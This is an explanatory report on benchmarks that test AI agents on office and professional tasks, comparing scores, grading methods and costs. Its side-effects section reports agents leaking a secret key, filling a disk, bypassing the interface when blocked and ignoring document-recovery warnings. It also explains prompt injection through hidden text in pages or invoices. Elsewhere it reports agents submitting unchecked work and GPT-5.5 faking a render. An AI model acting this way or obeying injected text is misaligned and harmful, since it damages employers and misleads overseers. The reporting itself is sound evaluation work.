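People tested for the original paper completed about 72% of the tasks, while early AI agents completed less than 10%. GPT-5.4 later reached 75.0% (LLM Stats), and in June 2026 R&D World (2026) listed five models between 78.7% and 85.4%. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% without extra access to page structure or code, and the best agent of any kind had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

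A model that passes the human score of 72% can't necessarily use a computer as well as an office worker. The human testers were college students, some of them probably new to the programs, and the typical task took them two minutes. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that made the test, also rewrote most of the instructions and checks in July 2025, so the newer models took a somewhat different test from the students.

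Epoch AI reviewed every task and found that most are simple. The median task needs six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only 12% need more than 20. About 15% of the tasks require only the command line, and in another 30% an agent could replace much of the clicking with scripts. Some models without a built-in code tool downloaded spreadsheet software to avoid the clicking. A rise in the score may therefore come from models getting better at programming.

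The review also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. One task is to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet magnified to 260%, and the checker accepts any smaller number, including a useless 10%. Another is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th, and the checker requires noon on both days although the instruction doesn't mention a time.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) examines how agents reach the final state. It divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 intermediate goals. AI judges, which Dong checked against human annotations, decide whether the agent met each goal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the ordinary OSWorld. Common faults still included clicking mistakes and actions unrelated to the goal.

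### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0*. It has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the median task in the first version. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls (single actions such as a click or a command) per workflow, compared with about 30 per task in the first version.

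The tasks come mostly from a small team of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, online discussions and their own work. The team built working copies of 31 websites, including a bank, a mailbox and a team chat. Information is scattered across these sites and the computer's files. In some tasks a new message arrives while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user a question. Two people independently completed every task to make sure it was possible.

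The best system at launch, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 20.6% of the workflows in full. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did worse on longer tasks. They finished between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

The agents also struggled with short tasks. Of those a person can do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. Many of the hard ones need a quick reaction, as with the drifting pop-up, or a look at the finished product, such as checking that an edited video plays properly.

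The agents could generally click and write code well enough. *OSWorld 2.0* groups their failures into five types:

- They missed information. An agent might forget the required file format, overlook a message that arrived halfway through, or guess when it should have asked the user.
- They acted too late, on a screen that had already changed.
- They lacked knowledge of the field. One agent built a plausible 3D model of a bracket from an engineering drawing, but the geometry was wrong.
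- They didn't check the result, or noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.
- They forgot things. A detail from an early document had often disappeared by the time the agent needed it, hundreds of steps later.

Every model spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. That is too little for work like closing a month's accounts, which requires looking for errors.

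### An expense claim from start to finish

One workflow is close to ordinary office work. The agent has to prepare and submit an employee's claim for the costs of a business trip in ExpenseFlow, an old-fashioned expenses website.

The agent reads the company's guidelines, which are already open on the screen, to learn which account code goes with each kind of expense and which documents it has to upload. It looks for receipts and electronic tickets in the employee's mailbox and for the matching charges in the bank account. Some receipts are cluttered with several amounts, so it has to pick the right one. The form also requires personal details that the agent can find only in an earlier expense report.

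While the agent is filling in the form, an email arrives that changes the claim. The agent has to notice the email and recheck entries that were correct before it arrived. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that no document explains, so the agent should stop and ask the employee. It then attaches the documents, reviews the claim and submits it.

Claude Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence for an expense claim from one application to the next, but lost exact details of the daily allowance and the attachments. In the run that *OSWorld 2.0* uses to illustrate failure to check work, the agent read the account codes, compared the bank charges and submitted the claim, treating submission as proof that the claim was correct. A submitted claim can still have wrong fields or lack a supporting document.

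Agents also had trouble in other workflows when instructions changed partway through or information was missing. In the purchase-order task, a chat message overrode an earlier instruction while the agent was reading something else, and a second message then changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact, unlike GPT-5.5, but missed one colleague's approval. In a visa application that lacked financial evidence, weaker agents submitted the incomplete form without asking the user for the evidence.

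An accounts clerk does all of these in the month-end close. A claim with nine correct fields and one wrong allowance pays out the wrong amount unless someone notices and sends it back to the employee.

### Full and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 produces two scores that people often confuse. Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as the right amount in a field or the right file attached. Full completion, also called binary accuracy or the strict pass rate, is the share of workflows in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average credit per workflow, so an agent that passes half the checkpoints in every workflow gets a partial score of 50% and a full completion score of 0%.

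At launch, Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of workflows and had a partial score of 54.8%. Since the finished workflows account for 20.6 points of the partial score, the unfinished ones earned about 43% of their credit on average. The successes were concentrated in some workflows. If each of 27 checkpoints had an independent 54.8% chance of passing, the agent would finish fewer than one workflow in ten million.

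Models with similar partial scores can finish different shares of the workflows. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and Opus 4.7 had 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% of the workflows and Opus 4.7 finished 18.2%.

The higher scores in later announcements include partial credit. OpenAI's 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra are partial-credit scores on the tasks that work without internet access. Simular's 73.0% for its agent Sai is also a partial-credit score, and Steel.dev lists Sai's full completion rate beside it as 28.25%. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took the 73.0% to mean that Sai could handle about three-quarters of the tasks without human help.

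The test has also changed. Anthropic ran its models on an August 2026 release with corrections to the task files and grading scripts, and later results use version 2.1. Scores in the table are comparable only within the same version.

| Model | Version of the test | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0, June release | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, June release | 54.8% | 20.6% |
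| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0, August release, offline tasks | 65.7% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, August release, offline tasks | 72.6% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.0, August release, corrected by Anthropic | 72.9% | 36.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0, August release, corrected by Anthropic | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August release, corrected by Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline tasks | 79.5% | Not given |
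| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline tasks | 81.5% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1, offline tasks | 83.5% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline tasks | 87.2% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline tasks | 89.3% | Not given |

Scores depend on the version of the test. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% on Anthropic's corrected files but 70.2% on the offline tasks with the official settings. Scores also depend on how many steps the model may take. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Opus 4.7 has a partial score of 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps and 49.1% with a limit of 500, while GPT-5.5 has 46.7% at 150 steps and gains little from more.

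Even so, progress since June has been fast. In July, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) called the strategy of using larger models and more computing "a dead end" and advised people to do the work themselves. Less than two months later, Anthropic reported its 41.7% full-completion rate. The corrections probably account for part of the rise from 20.6%, but scores also rose from Fable 5 to Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 under identical conditions.

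The results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, come from Agents' Last Exam, a different test of long professional tasks. Snorkel AI lists a pass rate of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a gap of 5.5 points with partial credit and a cost per task for Astra of about 5% of Fable 5.2's. Only about a third of the test's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so it measures computer use less directly.

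### Speed and cost

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters that GPT-6 Astra fills in forms and moves through web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, the model took about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the full set of tasks, a skilled person needs a median of 96 minutes. But the agent's partial score of 72.6% means that it often doesn't finish the job, while the person does. If somebody needs half an hour to find and fix the errors, most of the time saved is lost.

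Agents spend much of their time looking at the screen and waiting. In the original OSWorld 2.0 experiments, the scaffold paused for three seconds after every action, which adds up to 16 minutes over 318 actions. A model can reduce this time by sending several actions together, for example by filling in five fields before taking another screenshot. Being able to combine actions reduced the rounds of looking and acting that Opus 4.8 needed per task from 191 to 103. It also finished slightly more tasks this way. However, an early mistake, such as typing in the wrong window, can spoil the rest of the batch.

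Opus 4.8's best result cost about $72 per attempt, and it completed one workflow in five, so each completed workflow cost around $350. A person paid the $25 an hour used earlier for a bookkeeping clerk would do 1.6 hours of work for $40, though many of these tasks call for better-paid people. Sai cost $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed workflow. These figures exclude the cost of finding out which attempts succeeded, since the test has a checker for that, but an office usually needs a person to do it.

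### Side effects and hidden instructions

An agent can do damage while completing a task. In one OSWorld 2.0 workflow, an agent uploaded a software project and published a secret access key in one of the files. In another, the computer had 398 megabytes free and the agent downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, usually when something had blocked them. One agent repeatedly shut down a word processor and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

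Newer models cause fewer unintended outcomes. OpenAI tests this internally with difficult business situations, including ones where a model could expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Other people can also cause the damage on purpose. Everything an agent reads, whether from its employer, a web page or a stranger's email, goes into the same context as its instructions, so the model has to distinguish orders from material to work on. An attacker can therefore hide a sentence in a page or an invoice, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to forward a document or change a supplier's bank details. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

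Such a trick may make a chatbot write something false or silly, but it can make an agent with the company's mailbox and bank login send out documents or money. Human employees fall for fraudulent emails too, but a sentence that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy.

An agent that ignored everything from outside would be useless. The expense claim requires it to act on a new email, and agents lose marks in OSWorld 2.0 when they miss such messages. An attacker's email may look just like the legitimate one, so the agent has to judge whether the sender is entitled to make the change.

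Training helps models resist prompt injection. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, as its most robust model so far on an outside test of this. Employers can also require a person to confirm payments, or block the agent that reads outside mail from accessing the bank account. But these precautions take staff time or split up the job.

### What automatic checks leave out

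Even if an agent scored well on these tests, an employer couldn't be sure how it would do in their office. Both versions of OSWorld run on Linux, while most offices use Windows. OS-Omni, a test published on 27 November 2026, also covers Windows, macOS, phones and the web. Ellis (2026) reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents are more robust on some of these platforms than on others and still fall well short of people on long tasks.

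The tests also end when the agent submits its work. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks that end on delivery from responsibilities that stay open while other people approve the result or later events force a change. For example, an accounts clerk who submits an expense claim may have to deal with it again two weeks later.

A script can check only what its author thought of and could express as a rule. It can confirm that a presentation has twelve slides and the right total on the fourth, but not that the slides make the case the manager wanted. OSWorld 2.0 uses an AI judge for some things, such as whether an email suits its context, but the judge works through a list of yes-or-no questions and accounts for less than 12% of the total score. The designers also removed any task that remained ambiguous. Reliable scoring required this, but it excludes much of the work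 in which two competent people could both follow the instructions and one would still do better.

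## Finished work compared with a professional's

Two large tests use human graders instead of scripts. The graders compare an AI's deliverable (the finished file or product that a client or manager receives) with one that a professional made from the same instructions. OpenAI released the first test, *GDPval*, in September 2025. A month later, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released the second, the Remote Labor Index.

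Results on the two tests differ widely, even for the same model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did at least as well as the professional in 84.9% of comparisons on *GDPval*. On Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it did so in only 6.3% of projects, according to the test's leaderboard.

### How GDPval works

OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US output. In each sector, it picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. It used GPT-4o to classify the tasks that O*NET, the US government's database of jobs, lists for each occupation. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital.

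OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists all 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers, pharmacists, film editors and private detectives. Registered nurses are also on the list, but the test covers only their computer work, such as writing a care plan. About five of the occupations are clerical in the ordinary sense: order clerks, rental clerks, shipping and inventory clerks, medical secretaries and customer service representatives.

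The experts who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI turned away more than nine in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the expert's own deliverable. Other experts checked every task, about five times on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises a few of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list, following standards that the model must look up on the web. In another, a service representative at a government agency has to answer an email about a retirement savings plan. OpenAI has made 220 of the 1,320 tasks public. The median public task takes a professional five hours, and the work is worth about $175 at typical US wages.

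To score a model, an expert from the same occupation reads the request and the files and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. One comparison takes more than an hour. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the AI's deliverable better than the professional's (a win) or just as good (a tie).

The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, and work by xAI's Grok occasionally included the name "Grok". The experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the verdict on a single task depends a good deal on who grades it. These differences partly cancel out over 220 tasks.

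### From near parity to 85%

Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6% wins or ties. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, about three times GPT-4o's 12.5%. The best models came closest to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade.

Some of this was a matter of appearance. Opus 4.1 was good at layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate but lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. OpenAI then wrote a longer prompt telling the model to turn its pages into images and look at them before submitting. GPT-5 went from inspecting its deliverables in 15% of cases to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that PDF, Excel and other non-text files made up more than 80% of the deliverables, and that models did much worse against people on plain text,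 where layout couldn't help them.

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on *GDPval* in December 2025. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

On this measure, a model equals a professional at a score higher than the 50% people often assume, because a tie counts as a success. One version of GPT-5.2 tied in 21% of comparisons. Two equally good professionals who tied that often would each win 39.5% of the time and score 60.5%. GPT-5.2 exceeded that too, scoring 71% with 50% wins and 21% ties. Opus 4.1, which scored 47.6% in 2025, was further from parity than its distance from 50% suggests.

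The test may now be too easy to separate the best models. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computing power, scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary version. Some of the rise in scores may also come from training aimed at this kind of task. When OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could improve the score, the score rose.

OpenAI didn't include a *GDPval* score in its tables when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It instead reported Astra's scores on AutomationBench, Agents' Last Exam, and its own data science (40.9%) and design (50.0%) tasks.

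Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, still uses the 220 public tasks. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, judges compare the deliverables of two models at a time, and the results are converted into Elo ratings like those used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margin of error is about 26 points, so these differences are too small to rank the three models reliably.

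Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets a DeepSeek model at 1600 and measures the others against it. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead means judges would prefer its work to the DeepSeek model's about 82% of the time. The scale includes no human, so comparing either model with an accountant would require the professionals' deliverables.

### What the instructions supply

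A score of 85% doesn't mean that most professional work is ready for automation, mainly because *GDPval*'s experts did part of the job before the model started. They decided what the work was, collected the files and wrote clear instructions. The graders thought that 89% of the requests were well specified. For the month-end close, the equivalent would be giving the clerk the bank statement, the ledger, every receipt and a page explaining what to do with them. A real clerk spends much of the week getting hold of these things.

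OpenAI left out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or talking to other people. The model also gets only one attempt and can't show anyone a draft. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer, who may have to talk to the client before deciding to write a legal brief.

To test how much the instructions matter, OpenAI shortened the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The test was still easier than office work because the model had all the files it needed. Newer models may cope better, but the ordinary *GDPval* score doesn't measure this.

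A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. OpenAI asked other experts to re-examine a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. They judged 23% to be better than the professional's after all, about half acceptable but weaker, and about 29% unfit for use. The unfit ones included about 3% that the experts called catastrophic, a category for errors like giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

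GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the work that won was usable, roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, and nearly 2% were catastrophic. So GPT-5 produced usable work much more often than the 39.0% of comparisons it didn't lose, but an accounts clerk who made a catastrophic mistake in one task out of fifty would soon be fired.

Experts also needed time to check the work, 109 minutes on average. Using the formula discussed earlier, OpenAI therefore estimated that trying GPT-5 first would make an expert only 1.12 times as fast. Brand and Burnham expect that even a model with top marks would be an assistant for isolated tasks. People would spend less of their time doing the work and more planning, delegating and checking.

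### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole projects that professionals had already done, mostly for paying clients. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After removing unsuitable samples and adding a few projects from elsewhere, the researchers had 240 projects. Each includes a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable.

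The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The professionals reported these figures themselves. The researchers published only ten of the projects and kept the rest private so that developers couldn't train models on them.

Upwork divides its work into 64 categories, and the index covers 23. The researchers excluded physical work, such as local photography, and work that involves dealing with clients or working in a team, such as customer service and project management. They excluded search engine optimisation because it takes months to find out whether it has worked. They also excluded content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them would have revealed little.

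Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. Each evaluator reads the brief, studies the professional's deliverable and then opens the AI's. The AI's work passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators forgive a small flaw in the AI's work if the professional's has a similar one, but they can stop and fail the project as soon as they find a critical flaw.

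Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading work with rubrics, which are lists of requirements. They found that a design could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional, so they asked for an overall judgement instead.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, far more than on *GDPval*, but it is easy to agree when nearly everything fails. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves. They rechecked every project that passed, but only 50 comparisons from the evaluation as a whole. They found no good work that evaluators had wrongly failed, although with a sample of 50, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at launch.

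### Scores and failures at launch

Manus, an agent from a start-up of the same name, had the best automation rate in October 2025, at 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 2.1%, GPT-5 scored 1.7%, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Manus succeeded on only six of the 240 projects, and the order of the leading models depended on a single project. The six projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total, so Manus's successes were mostly in cheaper work.

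The researchers sorted the evaluators' comments on about 400 deliverables into four kinds of failure. A deliverable could have more than one.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistent files | 14.8% |

One video was eight seconds long when the client had asked for eight minutes. Some drawings looked like a child's, and one house looked different from one view to the next. The successes included advertisements, reports, an interactive chart, sound effects for a retro video game, and a singer's voice separated from the accompaniment.

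The first tests gave the models fairly limited resources. By default, sessions on the computer-use scaffold ended after an hour, and producing a deliverable cost $2.34 on average. Brand and Burnham also thought the scaffolds were a poor fit for the work. The scaffolds ran on Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or Fusion 360, a popular design program, so the agents had to use less capable alternatives. The setup may therefore have caused some of the failures at launch.

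### The floor plan

In one of the public projects, a client wants to redesign an apartment. The input files are a scan of the official floor plan, a close-up of the bathroom plan, photographs of the bathroom and some additional measurements. The job took the designer 22 hours.

The designer has to trace the old plan as a clean drawing to scale. The client also wants six furniture layouts and three bathroom designs, each with at least three renders (realistic images that a program produces from a 3D model of the room). The client wants the model files as well. One furniture layout then needs separate plans for lighting, electrical outlets, flooring and the toilet installation.

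Some of the difficulty is in small details. The official plan is metric, but the furniture layouts must be in feet and inches. The brief mentions a door between the living room and the veranda, and refers the designer to the additional measurements for it. The toilet must be mounted on the wall in a particular place. A designer who overlooks the door may put a sofa in front of it, which would make every plan based on that layout wrong too.

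The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares three newer models' attempts at this job. GPT-5.5's bathroom render looked good, but GPT-5.5 had faked it with an image generator. The actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface materials. A client who wanted to move the basin would have had nothing to edit, and a builder couldn't have relied on the picture for measurements.

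In an accounts office, an equivalent would be a neat summary whose totals didn't come from the ledger. Someone who read only the summary would be satisfied with it.

Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three, but its work still didn't meet the acceptance standard, which requires that a client could use the work without redoing it. The Center for AI Safety also showed a ring design and an animated advertisement by Fable 5, and thought a client would have rejected both as finished work.

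### Critics, budgets and newer scores

Fable 5 reached an automation rate of 15.8% in July 2026, or 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The previous best was 4.2%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard has no results for models released since then, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so 15.8% is probably out of date.

The models had much better conditions than at launch. Each worked in its developer's own coding scaffold, with added tools for using the screen, on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. Each model had up to 24 hours per project and could use a powerful graphics processor.

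The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic. The first agent, the worker, produces a deliverable. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots, checks them against the brief and lists its objections as a demanding client would. The worker then revises the deliverable and the critic reviews it again, until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The researchers found the critic useful because worker agents tend to overrate their own work. OSWorld 2.0 similarly found that agents submitted expense claims without checking them.

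The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The researchers set these limits so that not too many projects would reach them. If every attempt had used its whole budget, each accepted project would have cost about $600 with Opus 4.8 and $950 with Fable 5. The real costs were lower, but these maximums are high compared with the professionals' average of $633 and median of $200. The client would also have to find the one Fable 5 deliverable in six that was good enough.

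The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% can't be due to the models alone, because their scaffolds changed too. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is fairer, since both used the same scaffold and their setups differed mainly in the size of the budget. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, and the difference of 18 projects is too large to put down to luck.

### An automated judge

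Having people judge every project is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. It opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's in the proper programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. People had accepted 3.3% of the deliverables from four earlier models. The researchers adjusted the judge's pass mark until it accepted about the same share of those deliverables, then gave it work from two newer models.

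| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overrated the new models by a factor of two to three. The Center for AI Safety says this happened because judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's fake render, a judge has to open the 3D project and examine the room from several sides, and an agent that can't use the program well will just look at the picture. A critic agent may miss the same things, which limits how much it can help the worker.

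The pass mark may have made this worse. Nearly all the earlier work was bad, so the judge mainly had to recognise obvious failures. A pass mark that catches obvious failures may be too low for work that looks finished but has a serious fault.

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem. Its automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and it did worse at grading work by OpenAI's strongest models. The grader was based on GPT-5, and other research has found that models often favour their own output.

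The Center for AI Safety's AI judge did rank the models in roughly the right order. AI judges can therefore help show which of two models is better, even where they can't reliably measure how good either one is. This makes Artificial Analysis's ratings somewhat more credible, since an earlier version used an AI judge.

### Why the two tests disagree

| | *GDPval* | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
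| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them, drawing on their own work | Professionals supplied projects they had already done |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Video, 3D models, drawings, images and audio |
| Median human time | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 (public tasks) | $200 |
| What the judge decides | Which deliverable is better | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's |
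| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in the kind of work tested. *GDPval* consists mostly of research and writing, while Mazeika and colleagues removed most writing from their test because language models do it well. They excluded whole categories rather than individual projects that AI had solved, but their test still lacks much of the work AI does best. Reports and data collection were among AI's few successes on their test at launch.

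Some file formats also make the work harder. A model can create a spreadsheet with code and check it by reading the cells, but to make an animation it may have to use a specialised program, watch the result and notice that the movement is jerky. Having to produce more files adds to the difficulty. The typical *GDPval* task requires one file, while the apartment brief requires at least 25. If each of 25 files had an independent 95% chance of being right, all of them would be right only 28% of the time.

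Task length probably matters less than the table suggests. *GDPval* scores fell as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index the models did no worse on long projects than on short ones. Brand and Burnham suspect that the Index's projects take people so long because design work is full of fiddly details. The median tasks in the two benchmarks are worth nearly the same amount of money.

The standard of judgement also differs. An expert picking the better of two reports may choose a well-organised one with a wrong number in it, while a client might reject it for that error. But a stricter standard can't explain most of the gap. When OpenAI's experts looked again at the GPT-5 work that had lost, they considered most of it usable, so asking only whether the work was acceptable would have raised GPT-5's *GDPval* score.

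The type of work and the file formats are therefore the most likely main causes. To check this, one group of evaluators could apply the client's standard to deliverables from both tests.

### How much this shows about clerical work

The Remote Labor Index is a poor guide to whether AI can do a clerk's job. It only includes work whose result evaluators can see or hear in a web browser, which favours design and media. Video, graphic design, audio, architecture and CAD (drawing and modelling objects by computer) are among the largest categories. An AI that fails to animate a pair of earbuds, for example, may still be able to process a company's invoices.

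Some of the failures, such as sending an empty file or leaving out a third of what the client asked for, would matter in any office. However, the breakdown of failures comes from 2025 models, and an agent can notice a missing total in a spreadsheet more easily than a badly shaped ring.

The index includes some data entry, data analysis, market research and presentation design, but Scale AI publishes only an overall score for each model. A model could do all the data entry well and still score under 10%, or reach 40% by getting much better at animation without improving at office work. Mazeika and colleagues warn that even an AI that completed every project might do worse than people at the kinds of work the index excludes.

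*GDPval* is closer to clerical work in its subject matter. It has tasks for order clerks and medical secretaries, in the file formats that offices use. But it tests only the part of these jobs that somebody can write down in advance and hand over with the files. An order clerk also has to telephone a customer whose order makes no sense, and *GDPval* excludes that kind of task. The Remote Labor Index has no bookkeeping category. The researchers didn't rule bookkeeping out at the start, but it isn't one of the 23 categories that remained after they collected and filtered the projects.

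## Simulated office projects with scattered information

Brand and Burnham describe the tasks in *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index as well defined and fairly self-contained. In *Work Agents*, Xu and colleagues use "work openness" to mean the extent to which an agent has to discover the relevant files, rules and facts as it goes because nobody specified them in advance. Those two tests lack it, but several others create it by putting the agent in a simulated workplace.

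### TheAgentCompany

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a software start-up for agents to work in. The firm has websites for its code, shared documents, project plans and chat. Language models play the other employees, each with a name, job and responsibilities, and the agent can message them. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, finance and other office work. In one finance task, the agent has to contact the right finance director to clear up ambiguous points.

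Each task has several checkpoints worth a number of points. Usually a program checks them, but an AI judge assesses less structured work. The partial score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns 90% of the points but misses a checkpoint therefore scores only 45%.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the twelve models, completing 30.3% of the tasks with a partial score of 39.3%. Completed tasks account for 30.3 points of the partial score, so the unfinished ones earned only about a quarter of their available points on average, and most of them can't have been near misses.

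Those models are now well out of date. The test was also easier than a real office in some ways. The instructions were clear enough that a person wouldn't have needed to ask the requester for clarification. Language models played the colleagues, and they normally reply when asked, while a busy person may not. The researchers warn against using the results to judge whether AI could take over a whole job, because the test didn't cover all the tasks in any occupation.

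### AA-Briefcase

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (June 2026) introduced a test with much more material to search. Its 91 tasks are spread across four projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Each project imitates several weeks of work, with up to five tasks a week. The agent has to produce things like financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups.

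The projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, including meeting transcripts and exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. A single task can involve hundreds of files, some of which contradict each other. Experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months writing the tasks.

Judges grade each deliverable in three ways. They check it against a fixed rubric, with requirements such as using the right evidence or reaching the right conclusion. They also compare it with another model's work, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation.

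Claude Fable 5 had the best results at launch, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half the requirements. Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task, or nearly $1,000 per fully correct deliverable. The cheapest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about four cents per task and did much worse.

The 3% is hard to interpret because the results compare models only with each other, not with people. A good human analyst might also miss a requirement buried in 25,000 messages. Each task is also a fresh run, without the agent's previous submissions or anything it learned in earlier weeks. The agent's old mistakes therefore don't carry over, but the test can't measure whether it gets better at a job.

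In the newer ratings from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. July's Claude Opus 5 has 1653. The newer models are clearly better at these tasks, but the ratings are relative, so they don't show how far the 3% has risen.

### From missing files to missing details

Weaker models on AA-Briefcase mostly fail in obvious ways. They overlook files they need, submit something unusable or submit nothing. Stronger models usually produce a proper deliverable but miss some requirements. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes these failures as quieter, because the missing details become apparent only when someone combines several sources.

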